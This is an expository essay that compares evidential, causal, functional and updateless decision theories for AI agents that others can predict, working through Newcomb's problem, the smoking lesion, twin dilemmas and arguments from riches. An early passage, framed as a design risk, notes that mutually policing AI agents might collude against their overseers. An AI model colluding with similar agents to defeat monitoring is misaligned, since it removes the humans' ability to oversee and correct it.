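# Comparing decision theories for AI agents that others can predict

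## The theories and the designer's question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, adds up the products, and picks the option with the largest sum. The word "if" here can be read in several ways. The readings all give the same answer in most ordinary choices, but they can give different answers when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction.

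People seldom meet forecasters good enough for this to matter, but software agents might meet them often. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that others can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights. Another party could run the agent beforehand to see what it does, study its workings, or pit it against a copy of itself. A party without such access could still learn the agent's habits by watching it long enough. Anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice counts as a predictor.

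An agent's designer is the person or process that selects its decision rule, the procedure by which the agent chooses. A decision theory is a general account of how agents should choose, and an agent's rule may or may not follow one. The leading theories recommend different behaviour around predictors, so a way to rank them would help the designer choose a rule.

A designer should not automatically want an agent that earns more. MacDermott and colleagues mention AI safety proposals in which several agents police one another, in the hope that none will cooperate with the rest. Agents whose decision rule leads them to cooperate with similar agents could collude against their overseers. The standard problems leave out this risk because they measure only how well the agent does by its own goals.

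### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent knows all of this but not what is in the opaque box, and it wants as much money as it can get.

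| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that no consensus has emerged since then because people have failed to think about the problem concretely, and he spells out conditions that most authors leave unstated. One is that the agent has ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes. If all the thinking came earlier, it could causally influence the forecast, and the puzzle would lose its point.

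Neal also requires that the agent know nothing about itself that would make the predictor's general record irrelevant to its own case. His example is a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so she doesn't face Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor is right about 99% of people.

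### Two readings of "if"

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as "given the news that". The agent should choose the act that, once it learns it has chosen it, gives the highest expected value. Writing s for a possible state of the world and P(s | a) for the probability of s conditional on act a, the evidential value of an act is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × value of a in s.

In Newcomb's problem the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Conditional on one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99; conditional on two-boxing, with probability 0.01. So

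V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT recommends one-boxing, and would do so even with a far worse predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Neal notes that this holds whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

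Causal decision theory (CDT) reads the "if" as "as an effect of". The agent should choose the act whose causal effects it expects to be best. Philosophers have written this down in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. David Lewis's version from 1981 is convenient here:

U(a) = Σ P(k) × value of a in k,

where each k is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on its present act. The important difference from EDT is that the weights P(k) stay the same whichever act the agent is considering. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then

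U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing leads by $1,000 whatever p is, so the agent doesn't need to know how good the predictor is or even settle on a value for p. An agent that knows it follows CDT will presumably put p at about 0.01. It will then expect roughly $11,000 from taking both boxes and think that one-boxing would have got it only $10,000.

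The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the appeal of this reasoning with an example. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay the agent more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend without looking at the signal, yet EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. Defenders of one-boxing reply that most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers don't.

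A predictor that forecasts an agent by running a copy of it complicates CDT's recommendation. Neal argues that only a simulation of the participant's thoughts could make the predictor nearly perfect. If an accurate simulation of a mind has the same experiences as the original, a participant cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. A simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If an agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about what the real participant receives, one-boxing causes an expected gain of $500,000 at an expected cost of $500. Neal concludes that CDT recommends one box here. CDT's usual recommendation to take both boxes thus depends on the agent being sure that it is not inside the predictor.

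### Conditioning and intervening

The difference between the two theories is familiar from statistics, and the smoking lesion problem shows it without a predictor. In this problem, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but only because more of them carry the gene. Should someone who enjoys smoking and knows all this give it up?

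*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns a value of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer. The probability of cancer is 0.8 among smokers and 0.2 among non-smokers. These probabilities could come from a population of 1,000 people in which half have the gene, every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. If 400 of the 500 carriers smoke and 100 of the 500 non-carriers smoke, then 400 of the 500 smokers get cancer, as do 100 of the 500 non-smokers.

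Conditioning on smoking means supposing that someone turns out to be a smoker, so everything correlated with smoking may change too. Here that means looking only at the 500 people who smoke, whose cancer rate is 0.8. Intervening on smoking means supposing that something outside sets whether the person smokes, so the normal causes of smoking don't change with it. Whether all 1,000 people are made to smoke or all are forbidden to, 500 get cancer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines both theories using structural equations. In these, an intervention puts a fixed value in place of the equation that normally determines whether a person smokes, and leaves the equation for the gene unchanged.

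EDT conditions on the choice, which gives smoking a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining a value of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so it recommends abstaining. CDT treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the cancer rate at 0.5 either way. Smoking then has a value of −4 and abstaining a value of −5, so CDT recommends smoking. Most people side with CDT here, because giving up a harmless pleasure doesn't change one's genes.

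Philosophers have a reply on EDT's behalf called the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, then an agent who notices the desire already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that an EDT agent who reasons this way would smoke, but would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They add that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the correlation the agent is supposed to fear wouldn't exist, and they recommend that philosophers stop using the example. I agree that it is a poor test of EDT if the agent knows its own desires, but it still shows clearly what the two operations do.

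The two operations also require different data. MacDermott and colleagues explain that observing similar agents' choices and winnings is enough to calculate EDT's figures. CDT's figures require something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the acts and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. In such a trial of Newcomb's problem, agents assigned to take both boxes would finish $1,000 ahead on average, whereas one-boxers would finish far ahead among agents who chose for themselves.

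### Functional decision theory and the twin

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion have the same structure under EDT and CDT. In each, a background fact (a disposition in Newcomb's problem, a gene in the smoking lesion) influences both the act and the outcome the agent cares about most. A CDT agent therefore smokes and takes both boxes, while an ordinary EDT agent abstains and takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent that smokes and takes one box, so they propose functional decision theory (FDT).

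An FDT agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including inside a predictor. FDT's proponents compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048, we should not imagine the other still giving 7336. A good predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. When the agent supposes that its procedure yields "take both", it must suppose that the forecast was probably "both" as well. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT. In the smoking problem, the gene contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent holds the risk of cancer fixed and smokes.

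The weak point is the supposition. If a procedure in fact yields "take one", it is mathematically impossible for it to yield "take both", and there is no agreed method for working out what else would be true if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this may be the theory's largest open problem. MacDermott and colleagues say more bluntly that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know. Few academic philosophers support the theory, for reasons that one journal referee set out publicly in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

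FDT's reasoning is easiest to follow when the "predictor" is another copy of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical decision procedures each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. In CDT, q doesn't depend on the agent's own act. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, and CDT recommends it. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and get 1 each. In EDT, the agent's act is conclusive evidence of the twin's, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, and EDT recommends cooperating. FDT also recommends cooperating, because both twins run the same procedure and the agent is deciding what that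 procedure should output.

EDT can favor cooperation even if the twins don't always choose alike. If the other agent matches the first one's choice with probability r, the expected payoff under EDT is 3r for cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when r exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

For software agents, CDT and FDT disagree about what an agent supposes to be different when it considers acting differently. If two agents on separate machines run the same source code, an agent can suppose that the code compiled differently only on its own machine, which leaves the other machine unchanged, or that it compiles differently everywhere, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call these the physical and logical notions of causality, and treat FDT as a relative of CDT that uses the logical one.

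### Choosing a policy before looking

A policy specifies an act for every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and keeps to it whatever it later observes.

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million there. If the agent sees the million, CDT recommends taking both boxes, since that brings in an extra $1,000. EDT does too, because the agent already knows what the box contains and its choice gives no further evidence about that. An updateless agent takes only the million, because it follows the plan that was best before it looked, and agents with that plan usually find the box full.

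To get this result, an agent that chooses between policies must also leave the observation out of its calculation, as MacDermott and colleagues stress. If it first takes into account that the box is full, it will find that the policy of taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more.

Updateless choice can be combined with either conditioning or intervening, and they work out what each combination does:

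| | Newcomb | Newcomb with a full box in view | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box even in the original problem, because the agent's policy causally affects what the predictor puts in the box. It still defects against a twin, because the agent's policy doesn't affect the twin's. FDT, as they define it, is also updateless, but it cooperates with the twin because it uses a different notion of causality.

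### Acts, policies and rules

The calculations so far don't compare theories, so they don't show which one does best. Sjölander points out that both formulas score acts, and that neither mentions the theory that led the agent to the act. EDT recommends whichever act scores highest by its own formula, so that act's high score doesn't count in EDT's favour.

A comparison could score at least three things, including acts and policies. An act is a single choice in a given situation, such as taking both boxes when the million is visible. A policy also covers the other situations, including the one in which the box is empty. Scoring acts can favor a different choice than scoring policies. Taking both boxes earns more for an agent that sees the million, but an agent whose policy includes that choice will rarely see it.

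A decision rule, unlike a single policy, produces policies for every problem the agent meets. EDT and FDT lead to the same policy in the original Newcomb problem but to different policies in the smoking lesion, so scoring their shared Newcomb policy cannot distinguish the two rules. A rule can also have effects that don't pass through the acts it selects. Sjölander imagines that following CDT makes people too introspective and lowers their well-being, even though the acts it selects are good. For an artificial agent, the obvious effects of this kind are the computation needed to run the rule and how easily others can read it.

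Someone can rate one of these targets highly and another poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still hold that one-boxing is irrational. The choice of target also affects how a theory extends to agents that act repeatedly. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two natural ways to extend EDT to a sequence of acts and observations, but only one for CDT.

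### What a performance measure must fix

A performance measure is a rule for scoring theories or decision rules so that one can rank them. Sjölander complains, quoting examples, that authors declare one theory better than another without defining a measure. Defining one requires several decisions.

A measure of decision theories must specify what varies between scores: the act, the policy, the rule in one agent, or the rule in a whole population. In his own measure, he takes the perspective of a policy-maker who could impose one theory on everybody, and he accepts that a different perspective would call for a different measure.

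Comparing acts also requires specifying what stays constant when the act changes. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead if the contents of the opaque box are held fixed, but one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead if the contents change with the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that each way of constructing the hypothetical cases has its own notion of one act dominating another, which raises the question of whether any measure can be neutral between the theories.

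The comparison also depends on the choice of problems. Newcomb's problem alone favours EDT over CDT, while the smoking lesion alone usually favours CDT. With enough ingenuity, one can invent a problem that rewards almost any rule.

A measure must also specify what information is used to judge value. The designer judges before the predictor has examined the agent, while the agent judges after the predictor has left, perhaps when it can already see the million. The friend who looked inside the box knows more than either. The agent's probabilities may also differ from the actual frequencies, so the measure must specify which of the two to use.

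Finally, it must say how to combine results from different problems and different runs. Suppose an agent meets both Newcomb's problem and a smoking lesion in which smoking is worth $1,000. If the box's contents follow the forecast and the gene is held fixed, EDT beats CDT by $979,000 in the first problem and loses to it by $1,000 in the second. The theories tie if the designer counts victories, but EDT earns more in total unless smoking lesions come up more than 979 times as often as Newcomb's problem. A designer who looks only at the worst case in Newcomb's problem will prefer CDT, because an agent that takes both boxes always gets at least $1,000, while an agent that takes one box may get nothing.

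## Comparing what the followers of each theory earn

The simplest way to rank decision theories is to score the acts they recommend. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem and abstaining in the smoking lesion score highest by evidential value, while two-boxing and smoking score highest by causal value.

These scores don't settle which theory is better, because each is the quantity that agents following one of the theories try to maximise. EDT will get the best evidential score in any problem, and CDT will get the best causal score. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make the general point that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own notion of optimality.

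The same circularity can recur when the measure of success has a neutral-sounding name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bacon's 2022 proof that only CDT maximises "the expectation of actual value". The proof supports CDT only if this is the expectation that should guide action, as Bacon thinks it is.

Money looks like a better measure because we can count it without using either formula. We could put many followers of each theory through the same problem and see which group earns the most.

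### The argument from riches

One-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" by 1981, and the argument behind the taunt still goes by that name. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave it four steps in 2012:

1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
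4. Therefore CDT commits anyone facing Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

The first step follows from the description of the predictor, so checking it requires no experiment. A single two-boxer might get lucky and leave with $1,001,000. But in *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow's (2021) dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer points out that the more often people play, the closer their average winnings are likely to come to the expected return.

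The step from "foreseeably worse" to "irrational" is less clear. One could add the premise that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that an option's expected return is its evidential expected value, so that premise is simply EDT.

He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version doesn't assume EDT, but it leaves room for other explanations of the difference in wealth.

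### What the two-boxers were offered

Defenders of CDT have another explanation, that the one-boxers were offered more money. Lewis gave this explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), as did the philosopher James Joyce in 1999. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, a 2021 commentary on Ahmed's defence of EDT, spells out the offers. Every one-boxer who left with a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while every two-boxer who left with a thousand had a choice between $1,000 and nothing, so could not have got the million either way.

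With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the results for 1,000 people of each kind show both sides of the dispute:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers earn $1,000 more than one-boxers in each column. Their overall average is lower only because so few of them face a full box. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it is a standard reason not to infer the effect of an act from a difference between groups.

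The smoking lesion shows why. Smokers average −7 and abstainers −2, so abstainers could cite their higher average as evidence that they chose better. Yet smoking makes everyone better off by 1, whether or not they have the gene. Abstainers average five points more only because the gene is less common among them.

Wells makes the same point with "Bluecomb", a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others happen to take both. The one-boxers will get rich, but they would have been $1,000 richer had they taken both. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from a brain scan, the one-boxers are rich because they have whatever property the scan detects.

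A defender of EDT can reply that Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem. People in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no further evidence about the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. People in Newcomb's problem don't know what the scan found. Bluecomb therefore isn't a counterexample to EDT, but it does show that a large and entirely predictable difference in winnings is not by itself evidence that the richer group chose well.

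### The baseball bets

Lewis looked for a problem in which one-boxers would end up poorer, but concluded that the kind he wanted was impossible. He imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard, but found that this story contradicts itself. If an agent is convinced that the predictor rewards a certain act in advance, choosing that act is excellent evidence of a million. EDT then recommends the act, so it isn't irrational by EDT's standard.

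Arntzenius (2008) describes a different kind of problem in *No Regrets*. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, a bettor must make one of two bets. Betting on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. Betting on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win.

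If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet brings $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time. Her average result per game is

0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70.

A CDT bettor chooses differently. The announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win, so she still gives the Yankees a probability of 0.9. The Yankees bet then has a causal value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and the Red Sox bet −$0.70. She backs the Yankees every time and gains 70 cents a game on average, so in this case the "Why aren't you rich?" argument counts against EDT.

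Ahmed and Price answered that the argument mixes two points of view, and Wells agrees with them. Before the announcement, a bettor expects Red Sox bets to do worse, but EDT isn't yet recommending them. After the announcement EDT does recommend them, but by then she expects them to do better. Over 1,000 games for each kind of bettor, the results are as follows:

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average |
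|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sox bettor (EDT) | 100 games, +$2 each | 900 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |
| Yankees bettor (CDT) | 900 games, +$1 each | 100 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |

This table has the same pattern as the Newcomb table. The Red Sox bettor does better in each column but worse overall, because she hears bad news nine times as often as the other bettor. The defender of EDT, who relied on the overall average in Newcomb's problem, now relies on the columns, and the defender of CDT does the reverse.

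Each side has a reason for the switch. EDT's defenders point out that the bettor knows which column she is in when she chooses, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem does. CDT's defenders point out that an agent's choice helps determine whether a bet wins but cannot alter what is in a box. Each reason relies on the theory's own account of what matters in a choice, so the averages add little to either argument.

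The bets are unreliable evidence for CDT in any case. Arntzenius notes that he assumes the CDT bettor has no opinion about which bet she will make. Wells works out what happens if she knows that she follows CDT. If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox bet look better. But if she then expects to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees bet looks better. CDT recommends the Yankees only if she gives them more than a 2/3 chance of winning, which she cannot do while expecting to lose a bet on them.

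A CDT or EDT bettor who foresees this would pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. Both would then back the Yankees and earn the same amount.

### Who counts as facing the same choice

Both sides agree that the argument from riches fails when the people being compared had different options. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which the host offers followers of CDT a five-star menu and followers of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT followers eat better because they were offered better food, so their meal is no evidence for CDT. The two sides disagree about what makes two people's choices the same.

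Ahmed compares agents who know the same things when they choose. In Newcomb's problem, nobody knows what is in the opaque box, so all the agents are compared together, and one-boxers earn more. Schwarz compares agents who face the same facts outside their control. Those facts include the contents of the box, so two-boxers earn more.

Supporters of FDT group agents more broadly than supporters of CDT or EDT do. Suppose both boxes are transparent. CDT and EDT agents generally find one box empty and leave with $1,000, while FDT agents generally find $1 million in that box and take it without the extra $1,000. If everyone who meets a pair of transparent boxes faces the same choice, FDT agents earn far more than CDT or EDT agents.

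This is awkward for anyone who uses average winnings to argue for EDT in particular. They have to reply that it is unfair to compare the winnings of an agent who sees a million with those of an agent who sees an empty box, because the two face different choices. Two-boxers said much the same about Newcomb's problem. The replies differ because the agents with transparent boxes can see what is in them, but someone still has to argue that this difference matters, and comparing winnings can't show that it does.

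Schwarz admits he cannot justify his own grouping without begging the question, and he doesn't think Ahmed or the supporters of FDT can justify theirs. Bales (2018) likewise concludes in *Richness and Rationality* that the argument from riches ends in deadlock.

The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue tries to settle the dispute by giving both players the same opportunities. A one-boxer who played with the boxes that two-boxers usually get would find the million only 1% of the time, so she would average $10,000, compared with the two-boxers' $11,000. But the predictor would then be wrong about her 99% of the time, and the one-boxer in the dialogue objects that this is unfair too. The two players can't both be predictable and also get the same boxes.

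Gallow's two-boxer eventually stops appealing to equal opportunities and counts only the wealth that a choice creates. She compares what people got with what the other option would have brought them in the same circumstances. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000, however rich the one-boxers are. She likens their wealth to an heir's fortune, which doesn't prove that he invests wisely.

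Another of Gallow's games shows a drawback of this measure. One envelope holds $20. The other holds $100 if a predictor with 90% accuracy forecast that the player would take the $20, and nothing otherwise. People who take the $20 could have averaged $90 from the other envelope, so they fall $70 short. People who take the uncertain envelope average $10, so they fall only $10 short of the $20 they left. By this measure, taking the uncertain envelope is the better choice, even though it leaves people with half as much money. The one-boxer finds this silly, and neither character persuades the other.

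### A game with equal opportunities

Wells thinks riches can be evidence of rationality if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. Players may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000 on average. Both groups face the same odds, so the obvious explanation of the difference is that paying is foolish.

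Wells needs a game that is just as impartial but in which EDT and CDT disagree. Letting people look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem isn't enough. An EDT agent will pay not to look, because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents and expects that the predictor would have foreseen this. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the agent will pay up to $799,000. This is strange, but an EDT agent charged a small fee still ends up far richer than a CDT agent, so comparing their winnings doesn't count against EDT.

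Wells therefore keeps the coin, the cheque and the invoice, and adds a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for it, and operates the light by these rules:

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | A coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | A coin toss decides | Light off |

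Players may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it. The predictor does not influence what is in the box.

Assuming for simplicity that the predictor is perfect, an EDT agent that looks at the light pays for the box whether the light is on or off. If the light is on, paying would mean that the predictor forecast payment, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore has an evidential value of $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a 1/3 chance of the invoice, for a value of about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free makes the invoice certain, for a value of −$4,000, while paying leaves a 1/3 chance of the cheque, for a value of about −$3,667.

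An EDT agent that knows this about itself expects to lose $2,000 on average if it looks. If it pays the $2,000 fee and stays ignorant, it will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so it pays the fee. A CDT agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows, since the payment can't change what is inside. It pays no fee and gains $1,000 on average. Wells concludes that EDT's followers are poorer here because EDT gives bad advice.

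One reply is that the EDT agent earns less because it can't commit in advance. If it could commit to skipping the fee and taking the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and the difference in winnings would disappear. Wells answers that CDT agents can't commit in advance either and still do better, so this inability doesn't explain the difference.

Isaacs and Levinstein, who also reject EDT, raise a more serious objection, which they credit to Ahmed. They say the EDT agent and the CDT agent don't face the same decision problem, because they have different beliefs about what they will do. The EDT agent expects to pay for the box if it looks at the light, and the CDT agent expects not to.

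The agents in the original Newcomb's problem also expect different things of themselves, but they agree on how likely the million is given each act, and EDT uses only those probabilities. A defender of EDT can therefore reject Wells's comparison and keep the original one, but only by using EDT to decide which differences between agents matter. Even if the complaint is justified, an agent that follows EDT, knows that it does, and can't commit itself in advance will still lose money in Wells's game.

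### Paying for less worrying news

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a simpler case against EDT, with no predictor and only one kind of decision. Captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to free a prisoner called John (heads) or torture him (tails). Before doing either, they put him through two rounds in a cell with a light. The light matches the coin 90% of the time, showing green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

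CDT and FDT both advise John to keep his dollar, because paying can't change how the coin landed. EDT advises him to pay, because the red light means a 90% chance of torture if he is someone who doesn't pay. The light is weaker evidence of tails if he is someone who pays, since this may then be the second round and he may have bought the red light himself.

The exact probabilities depend on a disputed question about how John should update his beliefs when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one minority view, he has no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding another coin toss that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that John never has the same experience twice. The probability of torture is then 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Under EDT, he should pay if that reduction is worth more than a dollar to him.

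Averaged over many prisoners, those who follow this advice do worse. The captors torture 500 out of 1,000 payers and 500 out of 1,000 non-payers, and the payers also lose their money. Isaacs and Levinstein apply Ahmed and Price's four steps to these results. Not paying has the better average return, and everyone can see that it does, so EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option.

They concede that EDT would plausibly give different advice if it included a ratifiability requirement, which lets an agent choose only an act that still looks best once the agent has decided on it. They are sceptical of such requirements because in some problems no act would be permissible. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since John's evidence comes from what he actually does, and noticing his desires beforehand would not remove the correlation.

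A defender of EDT could still follow Ahmed and group the cases by what John knows when he chooses, which means counting red lights instead of prisoners. Among 1,000 non-payers, men who face torture see 900 of the 1,000 red lights, or 90%. Among 1,000 payers, they see 945 of the 1,090 red lights, or 86.7%, so paying does better by this count. But the improvement comes entirely from the 90 extra red lights that the payers bought, and paying saves no prisoner from torture.

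## Measuring the effect of installing a decision rule

When followers of two decision theories get different results, the difference may be due more to the followers than to the theories. Drug trials avoid this problem by assigning the treatment, so that nothing about the patients determines who gets it. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) wants to compare decision theories in the same way, but through thought experiments, since the description of a decision problem already settles what would happen.

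### Varying the act or the theory

Greene points out that an experimenter could set either the agent's act or its decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and that these interventions have different effects on how much money the agent gets.

He uses James Joyce's version of the problem. On Friday a psychologist predicts whether a man will accept $1,000 when she offers it to him on Monday. If she expects him to refuse, she pays $1,000,000 into his account that Friday. An experimenter who sets the man's act holds the deposit constant, because nothing the man does on Monday can affect it. Accepting then leaves him $1,000 richer than refusing would, whether or not he knows about the deposit.

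If the experimenter sets the agent's decision theory instead, she can't hold the deposit constant, because an accurate psychologist's deposit depends on the theory. Agents whose theory recommends refusing the thousand usually get the million, and agents whose theory recommends accepting it usually get only the thousand. This is also true if the psychologist tells them about the deposit before they answer, so the most successful theory recommends refusing in both versions, which neither CDT nor EDT does.

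Greene concludes that people who care about causal effects disagree about what to vary, not about how to define expected utility. They can accept both results. A defender of EDT might prefer an experiment that compares acts but lets the forecast vary with the act. That experiment favours one-boxing when the box is opaque, but it measures a correlation, not an effect.

In the smoking lesion problem, it makes no difference whether the experimenter sets the person's act or her decision theory. Neither affects the lesion, so abstaining gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. Greene adds that a person whose theory did affect the lesion would be facing a Newcomb problem.

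Neal's variant of the smoking lesion problem shows how measuring the effect of installing a rule differs from comparing people who already follow different rules. Suppose that everyone wants to smoke, and that the lesion that causes cancer also makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT. Followers of CDT will get cancer more often than followers of EDT. But giving CDT to the whole population wouldn't cause any extra cases, because adopting the rule doesn't cause the lesion.

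### Removing the effect of false beliefs

A decision theory evaluates choices using the agent's beliefs, while an experiment measures what happens. In Nozick's original problem, we know only that the agent has great confidence in the predictor, so we can't infer what anyone would win. If the predictor were a fraud who always left the opaque box empty, two-boxers would always do better, but only because the one-boxers were wrong about the predictor.

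Greene calls his solution an "experimental resolution" of the problem. He describes all the agent's beliefs that bear on the choice and imagines a situation in which they are accurate, so that the real chances match the agent's probabilities. He then works out the average result of each act or theory in that situation. For example, he would test an agent that thinks the predictor is 99% reliable against a predictor that is 99% reliable.

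He also gives the agent unlimited time and computing power. That is reasonable for a theory of ideal choice, but a designer may want to know how a rule performs on real hardware. To measure this, Greene suggests fixing a set of problems, the agent's abilities and a time limit, then ranking the theories by their weighted average success. These limits matter only when the experimenter varies the theory rather than the act, since an act has the same effects however the agent arrived at it.

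### Sjölander's score

Sjölander turns the idea of installing a theory into a formal score. In his structural equations, each variable depends on the causes named in the model and on a random term for everything else that affects it. A complete set of values for the random terms describes one agent, and the distribution of these sets describes the population.

The models include a variable D for the decision theory an agent follows and a variable M for its beliefs about the problem. In the smoking lesion problem, D and M influence the act A. The act and the gene influence whether the agent gets cancer, and the act and cancer determine the agent's utility U.

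Scoring a theory d involves intervening on D to set it to d for every agent. The score is E(U(d)), the population average of the utility U(d) that each agent would then get.

Sjölander makes two assumptions:

1. Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to consult. An EDT agent knows how people who choose each act fare on average, and a CDT agent knows how people would fare on average if everyone performed it.
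2. A theory affects utility only through the act it selects.

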